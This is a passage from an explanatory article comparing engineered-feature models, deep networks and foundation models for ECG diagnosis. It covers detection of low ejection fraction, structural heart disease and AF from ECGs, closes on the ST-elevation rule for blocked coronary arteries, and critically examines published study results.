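*On Merging Feature Engineering and Deep Learning for Diagnosis* (Zvuloni, Read and colleagues, 2022) compared three models on the same archive. The first was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each learn from a random part of the data and then vote. It received up to 557 features per ECG. For each lead, 23 described how the time between beats varied and 22 described the shape and timing of the waves. Most of the rest were clinical details such as age and sex. The second model was the network from the 2020 paper. The third merged the two by joining the most useful engineered features to the numbers in the network's last layers.

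They set all three models the same three tasks:

| Task | Measure | Features | Network | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose six abnormalities | Mean F1 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Predict AF within five years | AUROC | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Estimate the patient's age | Mean error, years | 10.6 | 6.3 | 6.3 |

The features and the network performed too similarly on diagnosis to say which is better. The network did better on right bundle branch block (F1 0.96 against 0.91), and the features did slightly better on first-degree block (0.83 against 0.81). The test set was again the 827 ECGs, of which only 11 showed AF alone and 35 showed only sinus tachycardia, the most common of the six diagnoses. One more missed AF case would lower sensitivity by eight or nine percentage points. Zvuloni and colleagues report that all the differences are statistically significant, but their method treats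 1,000 random subsets of the same 827 ECGs as 1,000 separate results, which would make almost any gap significant. They acknowledge that the test set is too small to rank the methods.

The AF prediction task used people whose first ECG showed no AF. About 1% of them had AF on a later recording within five years. The test set had 205,730 ECGs, so the network's advantage of 0.01 is probably not due to chance, but it is too small to matter much in practice.

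The network clearly outperformed the engineered features only at estimating age, where it explained 83% of the variation, against 60% for the features. The team attributes this to experts having designed the features for diagnosis, and none to estimate age. That seems right, though a richer set of measurements might have closed part of the gap.

The two approaches differed more in how much data they needed than in their scores. For diagnosis, the features reached their best performance with about 100,000 training ECGs, and the network needed about 500,000 to match it. For AF prediction, the features reached an AUROC of 0.85 with 100,000 ECGs, and the network needed seven times as many to match that. The network was still improving with all 806,000 ECGs, so its lead might have grown with more data. For age, the network was ahead at every training size from 1,000 ECGs upwards. The researchers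 tuned each model once, on the full data, and reused those settings for the smaller sets, so the network might have needed less data than these figures suggest if it had been tuned for the smaller sets.

Merging added almost nothing to the network, which suggests that the network had learned much of what the features already contained.

### The 2017 competition

Most research groups have far fewer than two million ECGs. In 2017 the annual competition run by PhysioNet and the Computing in Cardiology conference gave entrants 8,528 single-lead recordings from a handheld AliveCor device, each 9 to 61 seconds long. Entrants had to sort them into normal rhythm, AF, other rhythms and recordings too noisy to read, and the organisers kept another 3,658 recordings hidden for scoring.

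Andreotti, Carr and colleagues at Oxford entered the competition with both approaches, which they describe in *Comparing Feature-Based Classifiers and Convolutional Neural Networks to Detect Arrhythmia*. For the first, they computed 169 features and fed them to a combination of decision trees and a very small neural network. For the second, they cut the Stanford network from about 13.5 million weights to 1.5 million to fit the 50-megabyte limit, and trained it on extra examples of AF and noise from other sources.

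In cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the training data for testing, the features did better than the network, with a mean F1 of 76.6% against 72.1%. The network did better on the competition's provisional test, which used 1,000 recordings, about a quarter of the hidden set. It scored 83%, and the better of the two feature-based versions scored 79%. Oxford chose the network as its final entry, and it scored 79% on the full hidden set. Each team could submit only one final entry, so the features' score on that set is unknown. These results are weak evidence for either method, because the network led by four points on the provisional test but its own score fell by four points on the full set.

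The extra examples mattered more than the choice of method. Without them, the network scored 79% on the provisional test, level with the feature-based model, and only 62.4% in cross-validation. The extra examples did not improve the feature-based model.

Engineered features and deep networks tied in the competition overall. Clifford, Liu and colleagues report in *AF Classification from a Short Single Lead ECG Recording* that 75 teams entered and four tied for first place with an F1 of 0.83. The winning methods ranged from random forests on hand-designed features to deep networks. The organisers suspected that 8,528 recordings were too few to give the more complex methods an advantage, which fits what the Brazilian data later showed. Several top entries scored 0.95 or more on the training data, a sign that they had partly memorised it. A weighted vote of 45 entries reached 0.87, more than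 any single entry.

Neither approach could do much to overcome unreliable labels. Clifford and colleagues asked eight experts to relabel the 1,129 recordings on which the best algorithms disagreed most, and the experts' agreement was only 0.245 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The competition has since moved to harder targets. The 2025 task, described in Computing in Cardiology's *The George B. Moody PhysioNet/CinC Challenge*, was to find likely cases of Chagas disease, a parasitic infection that can damage the heart, from a 12-lead ECG.

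### A network against a commercial program

Hospitals use products like GE's 12SL rather than a researcher's random forest or an Oxford competition entry. *Validation of an automated artificial intelligence system for 12-lead ECG interpretation* (Herman, Demolder and colleagues, 2023) directly compared 12SL with a network owned by Powerful Medical, a Bratislava company that Herman co-founded and where several co-authors work. The researchers trained the network on 932,711 ECGs from a heart centre in Aalst, Belgium, and compared it with 12SL on 1,946 others from the same centre.

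The network had a significantly higher F1 on 13 of 20 patterns and scored about the same on the rest. For AF it scored 0.954 against 0.893. The gap was widest for high-degree heart block (0.813 against 0.526) and left posterior fascicular block, a conduction fault (0.901 against 0.495). The two scored about the same, 0.886 and 0.879, on the heart's electrical axis, which is the overall direction in which the impulse travels. A program can calculate the axis from the sizes of the QRS waves in a few leads, so there was little for a network to improve.

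Part of the gap in detecting heart block arises because the program diagnoses it less readily than the network. The program found 36 of 100 cases of high-degree block with one false alarm, while the network found 76 with 11 false alarms. A user who wants few false alarms might not consider the network much better.

The comparison also favoured the network in other ways. The version of 12SL dated from 2005, and doctors in Los Angeles changed a smaller share of its reports as newer versions came in. Two cardiologists labelled the test ECGs, and the team removed any they disagreed on, probably including some of the hardest cases. On the other hand, the network received only five seconds of each lead.

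The training labels were 12SL's own diagnoses. A network trained on a program's diagnoses can still outperform the program if the program's mistakes are scattered, because training mostly averages out errors that follow no consistent pattern in the signal. If the program always made the same mistake on the same kind of ECG, the network would learn the mistake too.

### When no rule exists

All of these comparisons except those for age and future AF concern diagnoses that doctors already make by reading an ECG. A harder test is detecting a low ejection fraction, meaning that the left ventricle pumps out a smaller share of its blood than normal with each beat. Doctors usually diagnose this with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, and no established ECG rule detects it reliably.

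Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, paired ECGs and echocardiograms from Stanford patients and defined "low" as below 35%. On 11,518 test patients, a network reading the raw signal had an AUROC of 0.94. A forest of decision trees using 555 measurements from Philips's ECG software reached 0.92, and a plain weighted sum of five measurements reached 0.86. The weighted sum is simple enough to write out:

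z = −9.10 + 0.00369·T + 0.0203·QRS + 0.0197·HR − 0.000476·D + 0.00673·QTc

T is the height of the T wave in lead aVR and D the deepest point of the QRS in V3, both in microvolts. QRS is the QRS duration in V3 and QTc the corrected QT interval, both in milliseconds, and HR is the heart rate. The sigmoid turns z into a probability. For a patient with a normal downward T wave of −200 µV, a QRS of 90 ms, a heart rate of 70, a D of −1,000 µV and a QTc of 420 ms, z is −3.33 and the probability is 3%. With a T wave of +100 µV, a QRS of 140 ms, a heart rate of 90, a D of −2,000 µV and a QTc of 480 ms, z is 0.07 and the probability is 52%. The sum has six weights, compared with 159,153 in the network, and a doctor can see which measurement raised the probability.

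Hughes and colleagues argue that simple models also transfer better between hospitals, but their evidence is mixed. At Columbia University's medical centre in New York, the network still did better, at 0.88 against 0.80 for the weighted sum. In the UK Biobank, a study of mostly healthy volunteers, the network fell to 0.72, or 0.74 in another part of the paper, while the sum held at 0.83. The network fell even though the team had tried eight ways of preparing the signal at each site and kept the best. They blame a difference in how the ECG machines process signals, which they could not identify. Only 96 of the 34,280 volunteers had a low ejection fraction. The model with 555 measurements could not be tested at either site because it needs Philips's full list.

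Other groups still build models of this kind. Kawakami, Doi and colleagues (2026) built one using numerical ECG measurements from 21,471 patients at two Japanese institutions and put it in a web application (*Web-Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF*).

The pattern also holds for a wider set of conditions. *Domain-Adapted Fine-Tuning of ECG Foundation Models* (Do, Do and colleagues, 2026) used 100,000 public ECGs from Columbia to detect six problems that echocardiograms had confirmed, including a low ejection fraction, thick heart muscle and faulty valves. Decision trees on 166 engineered features had an average AUROC of 0.80, and a network trained from scratch had 0.82.

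### Why networks win when they do

One reason is that early errors in a rule-based pipeline affect every later step that relies on them. Andreotti and colleagues point out that the filters, the method for finding the QRS and the marking of each wave's edges all affect the features computed afterwards. For example, marking the end of the T wave too late lengthens the corrected QT. A network has no such intermediate steps that could miss a P wave. This probably helps explain the wide gap on high-degree block, where the diagnosis depends on finding hidden P waves.

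The pipeline also deliberately discards information. *Paradigm Shift from Feature-Based Machine Learning*, by An, Bailey and Gregg of Philips, which sells feature-based software, compared models that tried to tell children's ECGs from adults' on 151,725 recordings. A model given a handful of features scored an F1 of 0.70. A network given one averaged beat scored 0.83, and the same type of network given the full ten seconds scored 0.88. Averaging the beats seems to have removed some of the signal along with the noise. The feature-based model was a simpler type and had few features, so its lower score doesn't show that 500 good features would have done as badly.

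A QRS duration of 120 ms means much the same on any machine, but raw voltages vary with each manufacturer's filters. The network skips the measurements and works from the voltages, which may be why it did so badly in the UK Biobank.

The purpose of the features matters at least as much. Sinus tachycardia is defined as a normal rhythm faster than 100 beats a minute, and first-degree block as a long PR interval. Heart rate and PR interval were already among the features, so the forest only had to find the cut-offs, while the network had to learn from examples how to measure them. The Brazilian labels made the forest's task easier still, because they were based partly on measurements. The features did worst on age, which ECG measurements don't define. Ejection fraction falls in between, since a weak heart tends to produce wide QRS complexes and abnormal T waves that the standard measurements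 partly capture.

Comparing results from different studies can make the gap between engineered features and networks look larger than it is. Hughes and colleagues expected networks to be far better at identifying people with AF from ECGs recorded in normal rhythm, because a measurement-based model in one study had done much worse than a network in another. Zvuloni and colleagues tested both methods on the same Brazilian patients for a closely related task, predicting AF, and found a difference of 0.01.

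More data improves networks more than feature-based models, but only up to a point and only on tasks where the engineered features miss useful information. For diagnosis, increasing the data from 500,000 ECGs to over two million did not make the network clearly better than the feature-based model.

A network can also learn several tasks together, so that examples of one condition help it recognise another. The evidence for this is suggestive. Do and colleagues compared one network trained on all six heart problems with six separate networks and found an AUROC of 0.850 against 0.846, but they had also retrained different numbers of layers in the two set-ups. Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, trained a single model on emergency patients' later diagnoses, deterioration and deaths. Its AUROC for heart-related diagnoses was 0.908, against 0.843 in an earlier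 study, and they credit the joint training. For admission to intensive care, the AUROCs were nearly the same (0.747 against 0.746).

### What pretraining adds

Training a network on another task first can reduce the number of labelled ECGs it needs. Zvuloni and colleagues describe an earlier study in which some of them trained a network to detect existing AF on more than a million other ECGs, then reused its learned features to predict future AF. These features scored an AUROC of 0.82 alone. Combined with engineered features they scored 0.91, higher than any of the three models in the 2022 study. The researchers credit the pretraining. But the pretrained features alone did worse than the engineered features alone (0.86), so the combination must also have mattered. Combining the two may be more useful when the network has learned from different data.

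A foundation model is a large-scale version of the same idea. Developers train a network on hundreds of thousands or millions of ECGs, and others then adapt it to many tasks. Much of this training needs no labels. In one common method, the network fills in parts of the signal that the developers have hidden. Other models do use labels. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (2026) reports that ECGFounder learned from over 10 million ECGs in 150 label categories.

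On the Columbia data, Do and colleagues took a pretrained model, ECG-FM, trained it further on the ECGs without their labels, and then used the labels to adjust its upper layers. It reached an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.82 for the network trained from scratch and 0.80 for the engineered features. Using a network accounted for roughly half the gain over features, and pretraining for the rest. Without the further training on unlabelled Columbia ECGs, the AUROC was 0.84. Two other foundation models, ECGFounder and HuBERT-ECG, reached only about 0.82, no better than the network trained from scratch.

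Broader tests show the same unevenness. Al-Masud and colleagues compared eight foundation models on 26 tasks with a strong network trained from scratch, because earlier papers had often used weak baselines. Three were often significantly better than this network at ordinary ECG diagnosis in adults, and most of the others generally failed to beat it. None was significantly better at predicting deterioration, death or intensive care. The best model overall was the team's own ECG-CPC, which has 3.8 million weights, while some of the others have more than 90 million. It is a state-space model, a type of network that carries a running summary along the signal and so can link events far apart in time. *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models* (2026) also found this type superior under every pretraining method it compared.

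The clearest benefit of pretraining is that it reduces the number of labelled ECGs needed. Al-Masud and colleagues report that pretrained models need 3.3 to 9 times fewer labelled ECGs to match the network trained from scratch. Those are the best figures for each model, for training sets equivalent to 250 to 1,000 labelled ECGs; the lowest are about 1.6 to 2.5 times. Even the smaller saving would help with rare diseases, where a hospital may have only a few hundred cases. *Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* compared two models that its team had trained on over a million ECGs, one with labels and one without. The one trained without labels did better when labelled cases were scarce, especially for long QT syndrome, an inherited cause of dangerous rhythms. The one trained with labels was 60 times smaller and ran 29 times faster.

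Pretraining reduces the number of labelled ECGs needed, but it requires a very large unlabelled collection. Sriram, Nenadic and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling ECG Foundation Models and Identifying a Threshold for Effective Representation Learning*, found no consistent benefit from pretraining on 400,000 ECGs or fewer, but a benefit across tasks with 600,000 to 800,000. They tested one type of network, so the threshold may differ for other designs.

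Researchers still use engineered features. *ECGomics* (2026) presents a platform that combines them with features learned by ECGFounder, and claims that the platform's accuracy is comparable to a network's and its output is easier to interpret.

Good results on hospital ECGs may not carry over to simpler devices. *FOUND-AF* (2026) compared nine foundation models on AF in four datasets. The top three had F1 scores above 98% on the easiest dataset, but six of the nine scored below 82% on another. *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer from hospital to point-of-care devices* (2026) reports results for eight models on lead I alone, the lead a smartwatch records. The paper's own model did best on a broad set of diagnoses from a German hospital archive, with an AUROC of 0.76. Five of the others, including ECG-CPC, scored between 0.51 and 0.54, close to guessing.

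## Finding weak heart pumping and valve disease in an ECG

A network trained on labels from ECG readers, whether technicians or GE's 12SL program, is unlikely to learn to detect a disease that those readers never recognise on an ECG. Hughes and colleagues avoided this limit by taking their labels from echocardiograms. They followed a 2019 study from the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026) dates the effective start of the field to that study.

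Training works the same way whatever the source of the labels. For a yes-or-no label, the usual loss for one patient is

L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

where p is the network's probability of disease, and y is 1 if the echocardiogram showed the disease and 0 if it did not. When a patient's heart turns out to be weak, gradient descent adjusts the weights so that p rises for similar ECGs. Nobody has to specify what a weak heart looks like on the tracing.

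*Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* (Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2021) says of these networks that "they cannot see what is not there". If the ECG held no trace of the disease, the network could do no better than to give every patient the same probability of disease, equal to the share of patients who are sick, and its AUROC on new patients would be 0.5. A much higher AUROC means that the ECG carries information about the disease, or at least about something that tends to accompany it, such as age.

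Simple ECG measurements already contained some of that information. For example, a weak heart often beats faster to make up for pumping less blood per beat. At Stanford, Hughes and colleagues found that the height of the T wave in aVR, a lead clinicians often ignore, detected weak pumping with an AUROC of 0.77 on its own. Their weighted sum of five measurements did slightly better than NT-proBNP, a blood test for heart failure (0.79 against 0.77 in the patients who had both).

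### Mayo's low ejection fraction network

According to the Mayo Clinic's announcement, its researchers screened 625,326 pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from years of digital records to choose patients for a study. In that study, *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram*, Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) trained a network on 44,959 patients to identify those with an ejection fraction of 35% or less from the 12-lead ECG alone. When tested on 52,870 other patients, the network reached an AUROC of 0.93, with a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%.

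A specificity of 85.7% means that about one in seven patients without the condition got a positive result. Attia's team followed the patients with these apparent false alarms for a mean of 3.4 years, according to Siontis and colleagues. These patients developed a low ejection fraction at 4.1 times the rate of patients with a negative result (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). Paul Friedman, the senior author, said the network was presumably detecting subtle electrical changes that come before the muscle weakens.

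The network may be detecting the first stage of heart weakness, but the follow-up doesn't establish this. High blood pressure or an old heart attack can change the ECG and also weaken the heart years later, so the network may be responding to a cause of the weakness instead. Patients who felt worse were also more likely to return for another echocardiogram, and the study could count only the declines that were measured. *Artificial intelligence-based identification of left ventricular systolic dysfunction from 12-lead electrocardiograms*, a study of 42,291 pairs of tests at the Heart Center Leipzig, found the same fourfold risk with an existing network. This makes a chance finding at Mayo unlikely, but the Leipzig study also depended on patients who returned for another scan.

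### The commercial version at four other hospitals

Mayo licensed the network to Anumana, which rebuilt it as a medical device. The device looks for an ejection fraction of 40% or less, the threshold used in heart failure guidelines, and rejects poor-quality ECGs. *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm* (Carter, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested it on patients from Boston, New York, South Dakota and Utah who had an echocardiogram within 30 days of an ECG. Anumana paid for the study, and several authors had helped invent the algorithm, but only Mayo held the data, and Anumana took no part in the analysis.

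Among 13,960 patients, of whom 1,096 had a low ejection fraction, the device had an AUROC of 0.92, a sensitivity of 84.5% and a specificity of 83.6%. It flagged roughly 3,000 patients, and 926 of them had a low ejection fraction, a PPV of 30.5%. The other 78% tested negative, including 170 who did have a low ejection fraction, so a negative result lowered a patient's chance of having one from 7.9% to 1.6%. Carter and colleagues suggest that doctors could use a negative result to put off an echocardiogram when nothing else points to heart disease.

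Many of the false alarms were in patients whose ejection fraction was just above the 40% limit. The device flagged 92.3% of patients with an ejection fraction of 30% or less and 13.7% of those at 50% or more. By subtraction, it also flagged about half of the 924 patients above 40% but below 50%. A doctor might well want to know that a patient is in that range, even though the alert counts as an error in the study.

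The headline figures leave out 2,040 of the 16,000 ECGs, which the device could not read. A filter setting on the ECG machine caused 1,719 of these failures. If every unreadable ECG counts as a wrong answer, sensitivity falls to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%, both below the 80% minimum the study had set. This way of counting is harsh, because a clinic would know it had no result and could record another ECG. But a hospital whose machines all use the wrong setting would get very little from the device until someone changed the setting.

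The device also missed more cases among patients under 40 and raised more false alarms among those over 80. It was less accurate in people with a history of heart failure or heart attack, though doctors would often order an echocardiogram for them anyway.

### EchoNext and the cardiologists

An echocardiogram shows the valves as well as the pumping, so it can also supply labels for valve disease. A damaged valve changes the ECG through its effect on the heart muscle, since the valve itself produces no electrical signal. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* explains that a narrowed aortic valve makes the left ventricle push against a higher pressure, while a leaking mitral valve overloads the heart with blood. Over time the chambers thicken or stretch, and the electrical impulse may slow down.

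In 2025 Timothy Poterucha, Pierre Elias and colleagues at NewYork-Presbyterian hospital and Columbia University published EchoNext, a network that detects many of these problems at once, in *Nature*. According to *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026), the study defined structural heart disease as an ejection fraction of 45% or less, a left ventricular wall at least 1.3 cm thick, a weak right ventricle, high pressure in the lung arteries, moderate or severe valve disease, or a sizeable collection of fluid around the heart. Pooling these conditions is practical because they all call for the same follow-up test. It also makes the target more common, which raises the PPV.

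EchoNext combines the raw ECG signal with age, sex and five engineered features: the atrial and ventricular rates, the PR interval, the QRS duration and the corrected QT. NewYork-Presbyterian says the team trained it on more than 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and echocardiograms from 230,000 patients, though the hospital's later account, *AI Model EchoNext Receives FDA Clearance*, puts the number at over 700,000. Its AUROC for any structural disease was 0.85 on patients from the developers' own hospitals and 0.78 to 0.80 at outside health systems.

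The team also compared the network with 13 cardiologists, who made 3,200 ECG reviews, half of them with the network's output. The cardiologists scored 64% without the output and 69% with it, while the network alone scored 77%.

Elias says that medical schools taught him and his colleagues that nobody can detect structural heart disease from an ECG, so the cardiologists were attempting a task they had been trained to think was impossible. The network's lead over the unaided cardiologists is therefore weak evidence of how well they read ECGs for rhythm or heart attacks. With the network's help, they gained only five of the 13 points that had separated them from its score of 77%. Copying its answers would have given them the same score, so they must have overruled it fairly often, and they were wrong more often than not when they did.

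The team then ran EchoNext for eight months, without the doctors' knowledge, on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram. It rated 9% of them, more than 7,500 people, as high-risk. Within a year, 55% of the high-risk patients had a first echocardiogram, and nearly three-quarters of those scans showed structural heart disease, twice the usual rate for a first scan.

NewYork-Presbyterian estimates that scanning everyone in the high-risk group would have found about 2,000 more cases. The estimate assumes that disease was as common in the patients doctors did not refer as in those they did. It is probably too high, because doctors tend to refer the patients who seem more likely to be sick. Even at half that rate, many patients with treatable disease would have gone undiagnosed.

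One patient in a later trial, a 45-year-old man, came to an emergency department short of breath and went home with treatment for asthma. EchoNext had rated his ECG high-risk, and an echocardiogram later showed advanced heart muscle disease. He had a heart transplant six months later. Elias has since founded a company to sell the technology, and the FDA has cleared EchoNext for six conditions.

### AF between episodes

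AF often comes and goes, so a ten-second ECG can easily miss it. The Mayo group reasoned that the atria of someone with AF might be slightly abnormal even while the rhythm is normal. They trained a network on normal-rhythm ECGs, labeling them as AF if the patient had AF on any other recording. For these patients, they used normal-rhythm ECGs starting 31 days before the first recording of AF.

*The Lancet* published the results in 2019. *Is machine learning the future for atrial fibrillation screening?* reports that the archive held 649,931 normal-rhythm ECGs from 180,922 patients. In the test set of 36,280 patients, 3,051 (8.4%) had AF on another recording. From a single normal ECG, the network reached an AUROC of 0.87, with a sensitivity of 79.0%, a specificity of 79.5% and an F1 of 39.2%, according to *A Systematic Review on the Effectiveness of Machine Learning*. The F1 was low because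 only about 2,410 of the roughly 9,200 patients the network would have flagged had AF, a PPV of 26%. Using all of a patient's ECGs from the first month raised the AUROC to 0.90, according to *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular diseases*.

Some of the other 74% may have had AF that no ECG had caught. To find out, the Mayo group recruited 1,003 people at risk of stroke with no known AF, scored their existing ECGs and monitored their heart rhythm for up to 30 days. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* reports that the monitors found AF in 48 of the 633 people the network had rated high-risk (7.6%) and in 6 of the 370 it had rated low-risk (1.6%). The rating therefore helps in choosing whom to monitor, although more than nine in ten of the high-risk group showed no AF during monitoring.

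Over a median of 9.9 months, 10.6% of the monitored high-risk patients were diagnosed with AF, against 3.6% of comparable patients in usual care. The study was not randomised, and most of that gap probably comes from wearing a monitor rather than from the network.

In Tokyo, Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022) confirmed in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG* that a network can recognise patients with AF from a normal-rhythm ECG. Accuracy was especially high when they included ECGs recorded after the first episode of AF. Recognising the marks that AF has already left on the heart, or perhaps the effects of drugs prescribed for it, may be easier than predicting a first episode. This affects how to interpret the Mayo result, which also included such ECGs. When researchers tested how well the Mayo network predicted future AF in a general population, its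 c-statistic (a version of the AUROC for events over time) was only about 0.69, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction and Detection of Atrial Fibrillation* (2026).

It's also uncertain how much the network adds to what a doctor already knows. *Artificial intelligence–enabled sinus electrocardiograms for the detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation* (2025) notes that few studies have compared such networks with CHARGE-AF, a risk score based on ordinary clinical information, and that their results conflict. A model that always answered "no AF" would have an AUROC of 0.5, so the paper is wrong to say that it would get a misleadingly high one when AF is rare. But its broader point, that a model with an AUROC of 0.87 can still have a low PPV, matches the Mayo figures.

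### Patients whom doctors chose to scan

Doctors order echocardiograms for people they are worried about, so networks trained using echocardiograms are trained on unusually sick patients, and researchers usually test them on similar patients. In the four-site study of Mayo's device, almost a quarter of the patients had already been diagnosed with heart failure. Good results in such a group may not carry over to screening people who feel well.

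Part of the problem is that a weak left ventricle is rare in the general population. Carter and colleagues mention a population study in Russia in which 0.6% of people had one, or 60 in every 10,000. At its 2019 sensitivity and specificity, the Mayo network would find 52 of those 60 and raise about 1,420 false alarms, a PPV of 3.5%. The true PPV might be higher, because healthy people in the community probably have fewer odd-looking ECGs than patients whom a hospital has scanned and cleared.

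The EchoNext background run answers the objection only partly. It covered people who had not had an echocardiogram, but the team could check the network only in those whose doctors later ordered one. The UK Biobank volunteers are a cleaner test because they had heart scans whether or not anyone suspected disease. The network of Hughes and colleagues did worse than the five measurements there. They argue that the healthier population is mostly not the cause, because it did not hurt the simple models. The best answer is a trial in ordinary practice. Halamka and Cerrato report in *AI-Enhanced Cardiology Takes Another Step Forward* that, in Mayo's randomised EAGLE trial, giving doctors the network's result led them to diagnose more patients with a low ejection fraction.

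### Other hospitals, other machines

Except in the UK Biobank, AUROC has mostly dropped by 0.01 to 0.07 at new sites. The size of the drop depends on where the training data came from as well as the network's design. *AI Applications in Electrocardiography for Ischemic and Structural Heart Disease* (2026) describes a study that trained networks for low ejection fraction on patients from different regions. The network from Massachusetts General Hospital had an AUROC of 0.914 at its own hospital and 0.905 elsewhere, while the one from Keio University Hospital in Tokyo also had 0.914 at its own hospital but only 0.856 elsewhere. All of the networks did worse on patients with AF, left bundle branch block or a pacemaker.

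*Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* (2026) pooled five external tests of networks that detect low ejection fraction, covering 101,875 patients, and found a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. The balance between missed cases and false alarms varied by study. One had a sensitivity of 92% but a specificity of only 65%, which can happen when a cut-off chosen in one hospital is too low for another. A hospital could correct this by raising the cut-off, but users of Anumana's software can't, because the FDA rule for this kind of device allows the software to output only a yes or a no.

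Mayo Clinic's network for detecting a narrowed aortic valve performed about as well in an Asian cohort as it had at Mayo, with an AUROC of 0.85, according to *External assessment of an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for aortic stenosis detection* (2025).

The most detailed outside test is of EchoNext-Mini, a smaller version of EchoNext. The developers have made its trained weights public, along with 100,000 ECGs. In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026), who had no part in developing the model, ran it without retraining on ECGs from 45,878 patients at a Boston hospital.

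| Condition | Boston patients who had it | Average probability from network | AUROC, New York | AUROC, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any structural disease | 47.2% | 44.4% | 0.820 | 0.790 |
| Weak right ventricle | 5.8% | 35.6% | 0.866 | 0.837 |
| Ejection fraction 45% or less | 16.0% | 39.9% | 0.852 | 0.835 |
| Leaking mitral valve | 8.8% | 37.4% | 0.806 | 0.806 |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 5.1% | 40.4% | 0.859 | 0.783 |
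| Fluid around the heart | 0.6% | 38.8% | 0.766 | 0.765 |
| Thick left ventricular wall | 22.4% | 41.9% | 0.734 | 0.679 |

The AUROCs mostly held up in Boston, but the predicted probabilities for single conditions were far too high. They were just as far off on the developers' own test set, so the move did not cause the problem. The probabilities rank patients reasonably well, but a doctor who took them literally would think a typical patient had a 39% chance of fluid around the heart.

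Otabor and colleagues found that a simple correction fixed most of this without any data from Boston. Write logit(p) for log(p / (1 − p)). Then

logit(corrected) = logit(output) + logit(share of training patients with the condition)

For a condition that affects 5% of training patients, the correction turns an output of 0.40 into a probability of 3.4% (−0.41 − 2.94 = −3.35 on the logit scale). In effect, it treats the raw output as if the network had trained on data in which half the patients had the condition.

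The echocardiogram labels also have flaws. When a field in an echocardiogram report was blank, the EchoNext developers counted the condition as absent. Their doctors checked 50 cases for each condition and found at most one wrong. In Boston, however, the field for fluid around the heart was blank in most reports. When Otabor and colleagues used only the reports where it was filled in, the AUROC fell from 0.765 to 0.680. They think the true AUROC lies between the two, because doctors tend to fill in a field when they already suspect something.

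### Answers that nobody can check by eye

When a program reports AF, a cardiologist can check by looking for P waves. No comparable check exists when a network reports an ejection fraction below 40%, and Siontis and colleagues, who helped develop Mayo's networks, accept that humans cannot understand how such a network reaches its decisions. The cardiologists in the EchoNext study may have overruled the network so unsuccessfully because they had no good way of telling which of its answers were wrong.

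The usual argument that doctors don't need to see the reason for a prediction is that they can check it with an echocardiogram, which works for positive results if the clinic has room for the extra scans. But negative results aren't routinely checked, and a doctor who puts off a scan because of a false negative may not discover the mistake until the patient has symptoms. Even a normal echocardiogram after a positive result doesn't quite settle the matter if the patient's later risk is four times as high. Neither test can confirm this higher risk in an individual patient, and a hazard ratio isn't enough to decide how soon to repeat the scan.

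## Finding a blocked coronary artery

When an ECG suggests a blocked coronary artery, doctors usually learn within hours whether the artery is blocked, because the next step is an angiogram. A cardiologist threads a thin tube to the heart, injects dye into the arteries that supply the heart muscle and films them with X-rays. If a clot has closed one of them, the cardiologist can usually reopen it during the same procedure with a balloon and a stent. The muscle beyond the clot is dying while the artery is blocked, so someone has to decide from the ECG whether to call in the team immediately, which hospitals call an activation.

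For that decision doctors rely on an engineered feature so simple that they can apply it with a ruler.

### The millimetre rule

The rule requires a rise in the ST segment in at least two neighbouring leads. In most leads, a rise of 1 mm on standard ECG paper (0.1 millivolts) is enough. In V2 and V3, where healthy hearts often show some elevation, the minimum is 1.5 mm for women, 2 mm for men of 40 or over and 2.5 mm for younger men. A patient who meets the rule has an ST-elevation myocardial infarction (STEMI) and goes for an emergency angiogram. If the rule isn't met but the blood contains troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, the diagnosis is usually non-STEMI, and the angiogram often waits until the next day.

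ST elevation is an indirect sign of a blocked artery. The link between the two is based on research from more than four decades ago, according to Sharkey, Herman and colleagues (2026) in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*. They add that North American and European guidelines disagree about the best criteria, and that nobody has prospectively validated any version against angiograms or patients' outcomes.

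The rule can miss a blocked artery because of when the ECG is taken. Early on, the only sign may be an unusually large T wave. A clot can also partly dissolve and form again, so the ST segment may look normal during the recording. The rule can also miss a blockage affecting the back wall of the heart. None of the 12 leads faces that wall, so a blockage there tends to show up as a lowered ST segment in V1 to V3, a mirror image that the rule does not count.

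Some healthy people have raised ST segments, as do many patients with an inflamed heart lining or a thickened ventricle, so they can meet the millimetre rule without a blocked artery. A thickened ventricle makes the whole tracing larger. If the QRS in V2 measures 30 mm from top to bottom and the ST segment rises 3 mm, the tracing meets the rule, but the rise is only 10% of the QRS, and one published correction for thickened ventricles requires 25%.

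Missed blockages and false alarms are both common. *International evaluation of an artificial intelligence–powered electrocardiogram model* (Herman, Meyers and colleagues, 2023) cites estimates that 25–30% of non-STEMI patients have a blocked artery, which doctors discover only at a delayed angiogram, and that these patients die about twice as often as other non-STEMI patients. In 15–25% of catheterization lab activations for suspected STEMI, doctors find no responsible blockage or find another cause for the raised ST segment.

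### Two kinds of teacher

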